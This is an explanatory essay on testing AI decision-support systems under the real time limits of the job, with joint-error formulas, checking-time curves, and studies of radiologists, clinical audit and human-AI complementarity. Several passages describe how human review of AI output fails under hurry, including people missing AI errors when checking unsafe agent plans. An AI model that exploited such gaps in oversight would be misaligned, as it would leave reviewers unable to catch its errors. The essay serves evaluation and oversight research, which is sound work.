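# Evaluating AI decision support at the speed at which it will be used

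## Why a test needs the same time limits as the job

AI decision support is software that recommends a decision to a person, who can check the recommendation before making the decision. For example, when a radiologist reads a mammogram, the software draws a box around one spot and proposes a score for how suspicious it looks. The radiologist can study the spot, compare it with an older image, and agree or disagree. Only the radiologist's own reading goes into the patient's record.

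Other systems act alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial on 900 people with diabetes in which software screened for diabetic eye disease without a specialist rereading the images at the point of care. It detected 87.2% of the people who had the disease and cleared 90.7% of those who did not. Because no specialist could change the software's result at that stage, these rates roughly measure the accuracy of the results patients received. For the radiologist's software, the same rates would measure only the accuracy of its advice.

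### What an evaluation can score

Evaluators can score the AI alone, the person alone, or both together. Offline accuracy is the share of the AI's recommendations that are right when it is tested alone on stored cases. Joint error is the share of final decisions by the person and AI together that are wrong or too late to use. By this definition, a correct reading that reaches the surgeon after the operation is an error.

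A model's score by itself can be much higher than the score of people who use it. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a large language model. Physicians with the model got a median score of 76%, physicians without it 74%, and the model by itself 92%. Graders marked the quality of the diagnostic reasoning, so the 92% is not quite an offline accuracy.

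Few studies score the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 included a score for the AI alone. On average, people working with AI scored about half a standard deviation higher than people working alone. In the 171 comparisons, they scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results varied so much between experiments that these averages predict little about any particular system. They are still a good reason not to assume that a careful person working with a capable model must do better than the model alone.

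Checking time is the time a person has to examine one recommendation before deciding. Operational tempo is the rate at which people must make decisions in real use, including busy periods. Tempo sets only an upper limit on checking time. A radiologist who reads sixty images an hour has at most a minute for each, and must also use that minute to open the file, look at the image and enter the result.

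### How the pair goes wrong

A person with an AI adviser can err by following wrong advice (overreliance) or by replacing right advice with a wrong decision (wrongful override). Overreliance gets most of the attention, but an accurate system creates many more chances for wrongful override. If the AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, a person who always follows it makes five errors. A person who corrects all five wrong recommendations but wrongly overrides one in twenty of the right ones makes nearly as many.

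Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without weighing other evidence. It is one cause of overreliance but not the only one, since a radiologist can examine a wrong suggestion carefully and still agree with it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the usual formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That definition covers two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when a radiologist recalls a patient because the software scored a harmless spot as suspicious. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the software did not flag it.

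Omissions are easy to forget when planning a test because nothing appears on the screen to disagree with, but they can matter a lot. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez cites, ten breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided and 39% with an AI that had missed them. Omissions probably also take longer to catch, because a reader can check a box on an image by looking inside it but has to search the whole image to find an unmarked cancer.

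### The argument in steps

The case for testing at the speed of the job runs as follows.

1. Those who deploy decision support count on its users to catch the AI's errors.
2. Catching an error takes time.
3. Deployment often cuts that time, because speed is one of the reasons for buying the system.
4. So a test that gives people ample time can overstate how safe the system will be in use.

In an invented example, an AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. Readers tested without a time limit catch 8 of the 10 errors, so 2 get through. In the clinic, where readers have a fraction of that time, they catch only 3, and 7 get through. The joint error of reader and AI has more than tripled, although the software and its offline accuracy are the same. This does not count cases where readers wrongly override the AI or decide too late.

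*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to detect anomalies and to disregard, override or reverse its output. It mentions automation bias by name but sets no minimum time for checking. Sánchez points out that a hospital could meet a "human in the loop" requirement with a clinician who countersigns recommendations without examining them.

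Catching a wrong recommendation takes time, because a person who checks properly has to look at something other than the recommendation. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, notes that the time spent instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output limits the speed-up. If a job takes ninety minutes by hand and the check takes fifteen, the assisted job can never be more than six times faster. If a seller promises to make the same job ten times faster, the check has to take less than nine minutes. Lijo argues that skipping the check is the most common way of saving time with AI.

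Military users expect humans to make the final decisions and AI to speed up the work. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and then that AI tools can turn hours or days of work into seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran with the help of one such system, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, but that total doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target.

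AI can speed up work without making it worse. In a Swedish mammography trial of more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support cut the reading workload by 44% while cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Total workload can fall while each remaining image gets as much attention as before. The argument for matching the job's time limits concerns the time available to check each recommendation, so an evaluator has to find out whether that time has shrunk.

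The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already considers time limits when deciding which decision-support software to regulate as a medical device. It exempts some software from device rules if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from that exemption, reasoning that a clinician is unlikely to have enough time for the review.

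### Premises that need evidence

The argument is valid enough as a warning, but it depends on several claims about how people behave, and these claims could be false for a given system.

The argument for testing under the job's time limits assumes that people catch a good share of errors when they have time. If they catch almost none, a deadline can't make them much worse, and even an untimed test will show that the system is dangerous. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, an experiment with a simulated face-recognition aid, gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because most participants failed to overturn the aid's errors even under low time pressure.

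The most important assumption behind matching the time limits is that people catch fewer errors when they have less time. The evidence for this is more mixed than the FDA's guidance suggests. The agency states without qualification that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing one conference paper from 2004. In the face-matching experiment, people relied on the aid more under time pressure but did not accept significantly more of its errors. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the aid made only two errors in each condition. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts and found that time pressure did not change how often automation bias occurred but made the resulting errors larger.

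Summaries of earlier research disagree about how decision time affects reliance on AI. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medical services, interprets earlier work as showing that people are less likely to follow an AI blindly when they have enough time to decide after its input. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), which reports experiments with logic puzzles, describes earlier work in which people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to revise a first decision. Both could be right for different tasks. Lower reliance is not always an improvement, because a hurried person who ignores the AI also misses its correct advice.

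Another assumption is that people use the time they have. Someone who trusts the software may stop checking long before the deadline, in which case extending it makes no difference. Lijo isolated this effect in an experiment, but the reviewer was an AI model, so the result is at best suggestive about people. When the prompt understated the drafts' error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of nine figures than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. If people react at all similarly, what participants hear about the AI's reliability matters as much as the time limit, and testers should tell them what real users will hear.

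Some workplaces allow at least as much time for a decision as the test does. The FDA's examples include software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, where the clinician is supposed to have time to read the guidelines behind the list. An untimed test may be adequate for such software.

The conclusion says "can overstate" because time pressure might sometimes reduce errors. Where the AI alone does better than the person and AI together, as in the GPT-4 trial, people with too little time to question its answers might make fewer errors. Time pressure also harms the work of people who have no AI, and Rosbach and colleagues found that AI support lessened the harm it did to pathologists' unaided estimates. Deciding whether to use the system therefore requires comparing the joint error under time pressure with the error the same people make at the same pace without the AI.

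### Three kinds of test

Reports of evaluations often use the word "accuracy" for results from three quite different set-ups.

| Kind of test | Who makes the decision | Time for each case | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline scoring | The AI, on stored cases | Irrelevant | Offline accuracy |
| Untimed test with people | A person with the AI's advice | As much as the person wants | Overreliance and wrongful override without hurry |
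| Timed test with people | A person with the AI's advice | As much as the job allows | Joint error, late decisions included |

Offline scoring is the easiest way to test a system on thousands of cases, and it finds faults that users cannot see. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers scored it on 38,455 hospital stays, as Sánchez recounts, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Clinicians could not have noticed this because they see alerts one patient at a time. But offline scoring doesn't involve users, so it can't show what people do with the advice.

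An untimed test may give people more time to check an AI's output than they would have on the job. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), experts graded a set of tests to judge an AI's performance and detect its possible errors. They worked under no direct time pressure, which the paper names as a limitation for fields such as aviation. Such a test shows roughly how many errors people can catch when they aren't rushed. Evaluators sometimes report the average time participants took, which is useful, but the test is still untimed if participants could have taken longer. Without a deadline, it also can't count any decision as late. Claims that a product "was tested with clinicians" usually leave out whether the clinicians had a time limit, which is the first thing to ask about them.

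Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of their images and none for the other half. The same experts worked under both conditions, so the difference between their results estimates the effect of time pressure. The limit has to come from the job, though, because one that experimenters choose to create stress may be harsher or milder than a real shift. People who work through a queue can also take ten seconds on an easy case and save the rest of the time for a hard one. A fixed limit on every case prevents this, so a test with the right average time can still put people under the wrong kind of pressure.

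## What to measure: the error of person and AI together

Three rates determine the joint error of a person and an AI: how often the AI is wrong, how often the person corrects wrong advice, and how often the person replaces correct advice with a wrong answer. Evaluators can measure the first on stored cases, but they need a timed test with people to measure the other two.

### The joint error formula

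Write e for the AI's error rate, which is 1 minus its offline accuracy. Write d(t) for the chance that a person with checking time t catches wrong advice and replaces it with the right decision, and f(t) for the chance that the person wrongly overrides right advice. The joint error is then

E(t) = e[1 − d(t)] + (1 − e)f(t)

The term e[1 − d(t)] is the share of all cases in which the AI was wrong and the person did not correct it. Most of this is overreliance, but it also includes cases in which a doctor rejects a wrong diagnosis and then chooses another wrong one. The term (1 − e)f(t) is the share of all cases in which the AI was right and the person wrongly overrode it.

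Suppose an AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 mammograms. The radiologist corrects 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations (d = 0.6) and wrongly overrides 10 of the 950 right ones (f ≈ 0.01). That leaves 20 uncorrected errors and 10 new ones, so the joint error is 3%.

The formula holds by definition, however people behave, but the sizes of d and f at a given checking time are open to dispute.

The easiest way to include late decisions in the joint error is to count only timely corrections in d, and to count right advice that ends in either a wrong or a late decision in f. Suppose 5 of the radiologist's 30 corrections and 19 confirmations of right advice came after the deadline. Then d is 0.5, f is about 0.03 and the joint error is 5.4%. An evaluator who drops the late cases would report 30 errors in 976 decisions, or 3.1%.

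The result also depends on what the software does when time runs out. If the AI's recommendation takes effect automatically, the 5 late corrections become uncorrected errors and the 19 late confirmations become right decisions, which gives a joint error of 3.5%. The radiologist has done the same thing in both versions. So an evaluator has to copy the real system's default, and should list late decisions separately because slowness and bad judgment have different remedies.

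People spend some of the time limit responding rather than checking. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019), a paper on how quickly observers find military targets, gives a typical delay of half a second to a second for moving a mouse and clicking. That delay is negligible in a one-minute task but takes up 10% to 20% of a five-second one.

### The checking curve

To predict joint error at different speeds, an evaluator needs some idea of how d(t) grows with time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a model of how AI affects work queues, use this curve for the errors that survive a review of length r:

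p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) exp(−kr)

Here p(r) is the chance that an AI output still contains an undetected error after the review. With no review, this chance is p₀, the AI's error rate e. With unlimited review, it falls to p∞, the share of outputs with errors that the reviewer would never find. The rate k, which Bartolucci and Vivo call the reviewer's verification skill, sets how fast the chance falls. A reviewer finds half of the findable errors in about 35 seconds if k is 0.02 per second, and in about 7 seconds if k is 0.10 per second.

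Dividing the surviving errors by e gives the share of wrong advice that gets through, and the rest is the checking curve:

d(t) = D[1 − exp(−kt)], where D = 1 − p∞/e

D is the largest share of wrong advice that people can catch, given all the time they want. If an AI errs on 5% of cases and a reviewer can catch at most 90% of those errors, p₀ is 5%, p∞ is 0.5% and D is 0.9.

The same reviewer will have a different k with different software, although Bartolucci and Vivo describe k as the reviewer's skill. A recommendation is faster to check when the system also displays the lab result behind it.

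The curve assumes that review removes errors, that each extra second removes fewer than the one before, and that some errors survive any review. These assumptions are reasonable, but Bartolucci and Vivo chose the curve for a theoretical model and did not fit it to data on people checking AI. The curve also does not account for reviewers who change a correct output to a wrong one, so f must be measured separately.

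There is better evidence for a related task, finding a target in an image. The US Army's standard model of this task has the same form as d(t), with a ceiling and a single rate. *A Search for Understanding* (Nicoll and Hsu, 1995) compared the model with eye-tracking data from trained observers who looked at simulated infrared images. The single curve fitted the detection times acceptably, but a version with two exponential terms fitted better. The Army's rule of thumb for the speed of search worked for targets that most observers eventually found but failed for harder ones. Plausible wrong advice is probably more like the harder targets.

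Differences between people also change the shape of the curve, because the average of a fast curve and a slow one does not have the same form as either. *What probability distribution describes search?* describes an experiment with 42 observers in which the best observers searched 75% to 85% faster than the average one, depending on the imagery. Suppose half of a clinic's readers have a k of 0.02, half have 0.10, and all have a ceiling of 0.9. Together they catch 76% of wrong advice in 60 seconds and 22% in 5 seconds. An evaluator who knows the ceiling and fits a single curve to the 60-second result would predict only 13% at 5 seconds.

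A person's chance of finding a target also depends on whether they search systematically. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, a NASA model of people looking for something on a workstation display, bounds the possible results with two extremes. In exhaustive search, the person looks at each region once, and in memory-free search, they may return to regions they have already seen. With 100 regions and 0.3 seconds per look, the exhaustive searcher is certain to have looked at the right region after 30 seconds, while the memory-free searcher has a 63% chance. After 5 seconds, their chances are nearly the same, at 17% and 15%.

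The exponential curve can be badly wrong at short times if checking requires preparation. The curve rises fastest at the start, but a pharmacist who needs ten seconds to open a patient's record can't catch a wrong dose in five. The curve is therefore safer for estimating values between two measured times than for predicting them outside the tested range.

### How the better system depends on the time

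In an invented example, system A errs on 5% of cases and is slow to check, with a k of 0.02 per second. System B errs on 8% of cases but displays its evidence clearly, so its k is 0.10 per second. The ceiling is 0.9 for both, and nobody overrides correct advice, so f is 0.

| Checking time | Joint error with A | Joint error with B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| 5 seconds | 4.6% | 5.2% |
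| 20 seconds | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 60 seconds | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 5 minutes | 0.5% | 0.8% |

In 60 seconds, people catch 90% of system B's errors, which is nearly all they ever will, and 63% of system A's. B's joint error is therefore less than half of A's, even though B is less accurate offline. In 5 seconds, people catch only 35% of B's errors and 9% of A's, and B has the higher joint error because it made more errors to begin with.

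The lines cross at about 7 seconds and again at about 135 seconds. Given enough time, people catch the same share of both systems' errors, so A, which makes fewer errors, comes out ahead again. A would also come out ahead on offline accuracy and in an untimed test where people took five minutes over each case. Choosing A on either basis would be right for a job that allows five seconds but wrong for one that allows a minute. A test with a one-minute limit would lead to the wrong choice for the five-second job.

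The result depends heavily on the assumption that f is 0. If users of B wrongly overrode just over 1% of its correct recommendations and users of A overrode none of A's, B's lead at 60 seconds would disappear. The example proves only that a reversal can happen with ordinary-looking numbers.

The idea that the most accurate AI may not be the best partner is older than this example. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled a user who either accepts a recommendation or solves the case alone, at some cost in time and effort. The user gains 1 point for a correct decision and loses β points for a wrong one. Solving the case alone costs λ points, and the user gets it right with probability a. A rational user accepts whenever the AI's confidence is at least

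a − λ/(1 + β)

For a user who is always right when working alone, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, the threshold is 75%. If time pressure raises λ, the burden of solving the case, to 0.8, the threshold drops to 60% and the user accepts more of the AI's weaker advice. A larger penalty for mistakes raises the threshold.

Bansal and colleagues then trained classifiers to maximise the expected score of the user and AI together. On one artificial dataset, this made a simple classifier 16.5 percentage points less accurate but gave the team a higher score. But on all four real datasets, which covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths, the team's score on the actual outcomes went down, even where the expected score went up. The users were simulated and never made a mistake when they solved a case themselves. So this work supports the logic of the ranking reversal but is poor evidence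 that reversals are common.

### When offline accuracy predicts well

If people accept every recommendation in time, both d and f are 0, and the joint error equals e. Offline accuracy then predicts joint error exactly, and a trial with people would add nothing. It is still a good guide when people check so briefly that they change very little. In the example, system A's offline error of 5.0% is close to its joint error of 4.6% at five seconds.

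The case against using offline accuracy is therefore weakest at the highest speeds, though one might expect the opposite. The offline figure misleads buyers when they assume that a person will catch most of the AI's errors. A seller might say that the AI is 95% accurate and that a clinician reviews every recommendation, leaving the buyer to imagine an error rate of 1% or less.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a paper on AI assistants that help people spot hazards, combines a person who is right 80% of the time with an AI that is right 60% of the time. It multiplies their error rates, 20% and 40%, to get a joint failure rate of 8%. In the formula, e is 0.4, d is 0.8 and f is 0. Multiplying the rates works only if the person is as accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the others. The paper's argument is conditional on weakly correlated errors, but people and AI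 often find the same cases difficult, and seeing the AI's answer can lead the person to repeat its mistake. If the person catches 40% of the AI's errors instead of 80%, the joint failure rate is 24%.

An assumed catch rate is less misleading if the researchers vary it, because a buyer can then see how much the result depends on the reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to flag mistakes in payments from SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The main version assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags. If they correct only 60%, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target when only flagged cases are reviewed, and 24 do when this is combined with ordinary review. If they correct 100%, the figures are 21 and 27. Lowering the AI's own detection rate from 80% to 60% gives 17 and 25, so in this simulation weak reviewers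 do about as much harm as a weak detector.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

READY is a method for deciding how much human review an AI system needs before an organisation can rely on it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audit cases. In each case the AI searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident it was. If its confidence reached a threshold, its answer stood; otherwise the case went to a human reviewer.

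Let c be the share of cases that the AI settles alone, a the share of those that it gets right, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c·a + (1 − c)h

and the joint error is 1 − R, as long as no decision is late. Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose the threshold that needed the least review, then tested that threshold on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at or above the target.

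On its own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of cases right and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a reviewer and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Sonnet 5 also had the higher estimated reliability, 85.6% against 82.8%. It did better because its stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random from a model's own answers, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and about 60% for GPT-5.4.

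This shows well that offline accuracy omits the human review a buyer has to pay for. The exact gap is less reliable, because many systems state only a few different confidence levels, so the amount of review changes in jumps. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had identical accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax 33.9%, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen overshot the target.

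More importantly, no human reviewed anything. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would settle 90% of their cases correctly, and they present their results as conditional on that figure. It also caps the result, since no system in the study could reach a reliability above 90%. They then repeated the whole procedure with other values:

| Assumed success of human review | Review needed for GPT-5.4 | Review needed for Sonnet 5 |
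|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The difference between the two systems made the study interesting, but it depends heavily on how good the reviewers are, which nobody measured. The difference almost disappears with perfect reviewers and is large with weaker ones.

That number is also likely to change as the workload grows. If a hospital has 1,000 audits and 50 hours for review, reviewers can spend about 10 minutes on each case that needs checking with Sonnet 5 and less than 8 with GPT-5.4. If shorter reviews are worse, reviewers also check GPT-5.4's cases less well, and the true gap between the systems is larger than the one in the study.

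A single success rate for review also doesn't show how often reviewers miss the AI's errors and how often they override its right answers. Suppose the AI is wrong in 40% of the cases it sends for review. Reviewers who correct 75% of the wrong answers and never change a right one succeed in 90% of cases. So do reviewers who correct 90% of the wrong answers but change 10% of the right ones to wrong ones. Training that makes people more suspicious of the AI would probably help the reviewers who miss errors and hurt the ones who already override too much.

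### When checking helps

Checking lowers the error rate only if people correct more errors than they introduce. In the formula, E is smaller than e exactly when

e·d > (1 − e)f

If an AI is wrong on 5% of cases, and the people using it correct 40% of the wrong advice and override 3% of the right advice, then per 10,000 cases they correct 200 errors and introduce 285. The joint error rate is 5.85%, so the organisation would have made fewer errors by accepting all of the AI's advice. Here, the check is counterproductive if people override more than 2.1% of the right advice, so even a rate that sounds low, such as 3%, is too high.

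The condition can be rearranged as d/f > (1 − e)/e, which shows that a better AI is harder to improve on. When the AI is wrong on 20% of cases, a person has to be more than 4 times as likely to correct wrong advice as to spoil right advice. At 5% this rises to more than 19 times, and at 1% to more than 99 times. If the AI improves and the reviewers stay the same, a check that used to help can start to do harm. This may partly explain why, in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

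The condition also implies a minimum useful checking time. If users wrongly overrode 1% of correct advice at every speed, those using system A from the earlier example would need about 12 seconds per case for checking to do more good than harm, and those using system B would need less than 2 seconds. We would need to measure whether this rate stays constant as time shrinks, because hurried people might make more slips or might stop overriding altogether.

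The condition compares checking only with automatic acceptance, so an evaluator still needs the comparison with people who have no AI.

### Splitting the total by whether the AI was right

Total accuracy can stay almost the same while people become much worse at catching errors, because gains and losses can cancel out. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and recognising unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three voted on each answer. In one condition they worked without help, and in another they saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and each with a short justification.

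Accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% with the candidates because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. With the candidates, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the questions that Sonnet got right. Per 1,000 questions, that is roughly 56 fewer right answers where the AI was wrong and 48 more where it was right.

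With a different form of help, in which Google's Gemini model divided the task into smaller parts and filled in most of them, total accuracy rose to 64.5%. Accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong still fell, from 36.2% to 21.8%. The overall result is an improvement for some purposes, but if the people are there to catch the AI's errors, it is a serious loss that an evaluator would miss by looking only at the totals.

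Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish that the help caused the differences. They also classified questions by the answer the AI gave in a separate run, which did not always match the advice shown on the screen. A trial meant to estimate d and f should record the exact advice each person saw.

An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found a similar pattern on difficult questions. It looked at 122 items on which the AI had low confidence, of which the AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the AI's two best answers made them much more accurate on the 46 but gave no meaningful gain on the 76. This is a problem for any arrangement like READY's, which sends people the cases where the AI is unsure.

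The AI's errors are also worth splitting by type. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people labelled videos as "flowing" or "stalled" with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The researchers tuned the AI either to find as many stalled videos as possible or to avoid false alarms. People were more likely to reject a false alarm from the AI tuned to find stalled videos. The catch rate for false alarms therefore depended on how the AI was tuned, so an evaluator who retunes a system can't assume that the old value of d still applies.

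### Weighting errors by harm

Joint error counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan equally. Suppose two reading arrangements each make 20 errors per 1,000 patients. The first misses 5 cancers and sends 15 healthy people for follow-up scans, while the second misses 15 cancers and sends 5 healthy people. If a missed cancer does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, the first arrangement does as much harm as 115 unnecessary scans and the second as much as 305.

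An evaluator weights the formula by assigning a loss to each kind of final error, multiplying that loss by how often the error occurs, and adding up the results. Late decisions get their own loss, because a diagnosis that comes an hour late may be harmless in one clinic and fatal in another. Bartolucci and Vivo include correction time, harm to customers, legal exposure and audit costs in the loss from an error that escapes review.

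Weighting errors by harm can change whether checking is worthwhile. In the example where checking raised the error rate from 5% to 5.85%, people corrected 200 errors and introduced 285. Checking still reduces total harm if the errors they correct are on average more than 1.43 times as harmful as the ones they introduce. A radiologist who overrides many harmless recommendations to catch a few missed cancers may be doing the right thing.

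In the study by Shi and colleagues, people's accuracy on detailed plans that were unsafe fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the divided task. Their accuracy on safe plans went up. Someone who thinks approving an unsafe plan is much worse than rejecting a safe one would therefore judge both forms of help more harshly than total accuracy suggests.

An evaluator who picks the weights after seeing the results can often make the preferred system win. Chatrath and colleagues require evaluators to set the measure of loss and its acceptable level before they look at the test cases. Where the weights are controversial, it is better to publish the number of each kind of error and let readers apply their own weights.

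An average can also hide a small number of disasters, so READY has an optional limit on conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Estimating it takes a lot of data. In a test with 375 cases, like the one in the clinical audit study, the worst 1% is about four cases. If four cases are too few for a useful estimate, Chatrath and colleagues want the evaluator to report insufficient evidence and leave the limit unchanged.

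## Finding how much checking time people will have

Joint error depends on checking time, so an evaluator has to find out how much time the job allows before setting a time limit for a test. If people already do the work without the AI, the evaluator can get most of the answer from how many cases arrive and how long staff can spend on each one. The evaluator then has to forecast how the AI will change both.

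### Measuring the work as it is now

The easiest place to start is the event log, the record that software keeps of each user's actions. For each case, the evaluator needs to know when it arrived, when someone opened it and when that person entered a decision. A few weeks of logs, including some bad weeks, give the arrival rate for each hour and a first estimate of the time per case.

That estimate depends on how the analyst treats gaps between clicks. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies and found that analysts assumed a user had stopped working after anything from 5 seconds to 5 minutes without activity. If a doctor reads a patient's notes for 40 seconds without touching the mouse, a five-second cut-off counts nearly all of that time as absence, while a one-minute cut-off counts it as work. The choice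 of cut-off matters a lot here because careful checking is mostly reading. Only eight of the 102 studies reported comparing their measures with another source.

Someone should therefore watch the work as well. Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues (2026) combined observation with computer logs in *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*. In 2019 an observer followed 20 emergency doctors for one shift each and recorded on a tablet what each doctor was mainly doing, while logs covered only computer work after the shift. The doctors switched tasks often and spent a median of 34% of the shift at a computer, or about 20 minutes in each hour. Doctors in that department would have to fit any AI advice into those 20 minutes, along with notes, orders and test results.

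An observer can also test whether the log is accurate. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared logged and observed times for 101 clinic visits. For doctors' log-ins, the average difference was close to zero, but the differences for individual log-ins were much larger. These errors cancel out in an average over many visits, but they can be much longer than a ten-second decision.

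The next step is to subtract interruptions from the total. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* cites workflow studies which found that radiologists are interrupted once every 4 to 12 minutes during working hours, and that radiologists on call spend about 37% of their time on tasks other than reading images. That leaves about 38 minutes of each on-call hour for reading images. A radiologist who takes a call in the middle of a case probably loses more time than the call itself takes, because they have to find their place again.

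### Why time on screen is not checking time

A person with a case open may be typing, reading the AI's advice or looking for something the AI missed. For *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected lesions. On images where a box correctly marked a lesion, the boxes added 4.9 seconds to the reading time but only 1.3 seconds to the time spent looking at the lesion. With the boxes, the radiologists' median reading times ranged from about 5 to 15 seconds, of which they spent 1 to 3 seconds looking at the lesion.

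The radiologists used the other seconds to look over about ten percentage points more of the lungs. So a radiologist with 15 seconds for an image has less than 15 seconds to judge the AI's mark. The exact figures are weak evidence, because only three radiologists took part, and all of them read the images with boxes first, when the task was least familiar.

Time on screen can also fall for reasons unrelated to checking. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) timed eight radiologists in Singapore from opening a chest X-ray to finishing the report. The median fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds with AI, and to 12 seconds for images the AI classed as normal. The AI also drafted the report, so these times don't show how much of the saving came from less typing and how much from less looking. The radiologists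 had already read the same images without AI, and different systems timed the two sessions. The unaided times are nearly all in whole minutes, which is too coarse to measure a check that takes seconds. The study did not assess accuracy.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by reproducing the whole task in the test, including the typing, and limiting the total time. The evaluator then doesn't need to know how people divide their time. If the test covers only the decision, the evaluator has to subtract the time taken by the rest of the task from the limit.

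Logs are also limited because they record how long people took, not how long they had. A radiologist who closes a case after 14 seconds may have had a minute to spare or forty more cases due before noon.

### Turning workload into seconds per item

The time available to check each item is the number of reviewers multiplied by the usable time each has in an hour, divided by the number of items that arrive in that hour. Three reviewers with 50 usable minutes each have 9,000 seconds between them, which allows 30 seconds per item at 300 items an hour and 10 seconds at 900.

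The usable minutes should be measured as carefully as the arrival rate. If the three reviewers are on-call radiologists with 38 usable minutes an hour each, they have about 23 seconds per item at 300 items an hour and less than 8 seconds at 900.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the same limit as a rule that volume multiplied by the time each item needs must not exceed the reviewers' time. When it does, reviewers have to skip some items or check each one less thoroughly. At 900 items an hour, they could give every item 10 seconds or give a third of them 30 seconds. Spreading the time catches more errors than checking a random third, unless preparation uses up most of the 10 seconds. The average is 10 seconds per item either way, so the evaluator has to watch what reviewers do.

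Averages also hide busy periods. Suppose 200 items arrive in each of seven hours and 900 in the eighth, and reviewers must clear every item within the hour. Over the day they have an average of 31 seconds per item, but the 39% of items that arrive in the busy hour get 10 seconds each, while the others get 45. For system B, the easier one to check in the earlier example, an evaluator using the 31-second average would predict that people catch 86% of the AI's errors, but they would catch only 76%.

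Busy periods can matter even more than this, because the cases may also be harder. Bartolucci and Vivo give peak-hour customer service and urgent legal review as examples where volume and difficulty tend to rise together. But if the items can wait until a quiet hour, reviewers can spread the peak over the day, and the average is a better guide.

An evaluator should report the spread of times across items and list the busiest hours separately. The mean alone can be misleading even when the workload is steady. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median reading time fell from 6 to 3 seconds with AI, while the mean fell from 28 to 9.5 seconds. No single time limit would suit all of those readings.

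### What a queue does to the time for each item

The 30 seconds in the capacity example is an upper limit that a real team can't reach. Items arrive irregularly, so reviewers who need every usable second to keep up have no time to recover from a busy few minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model can help estimate how much slack they need.

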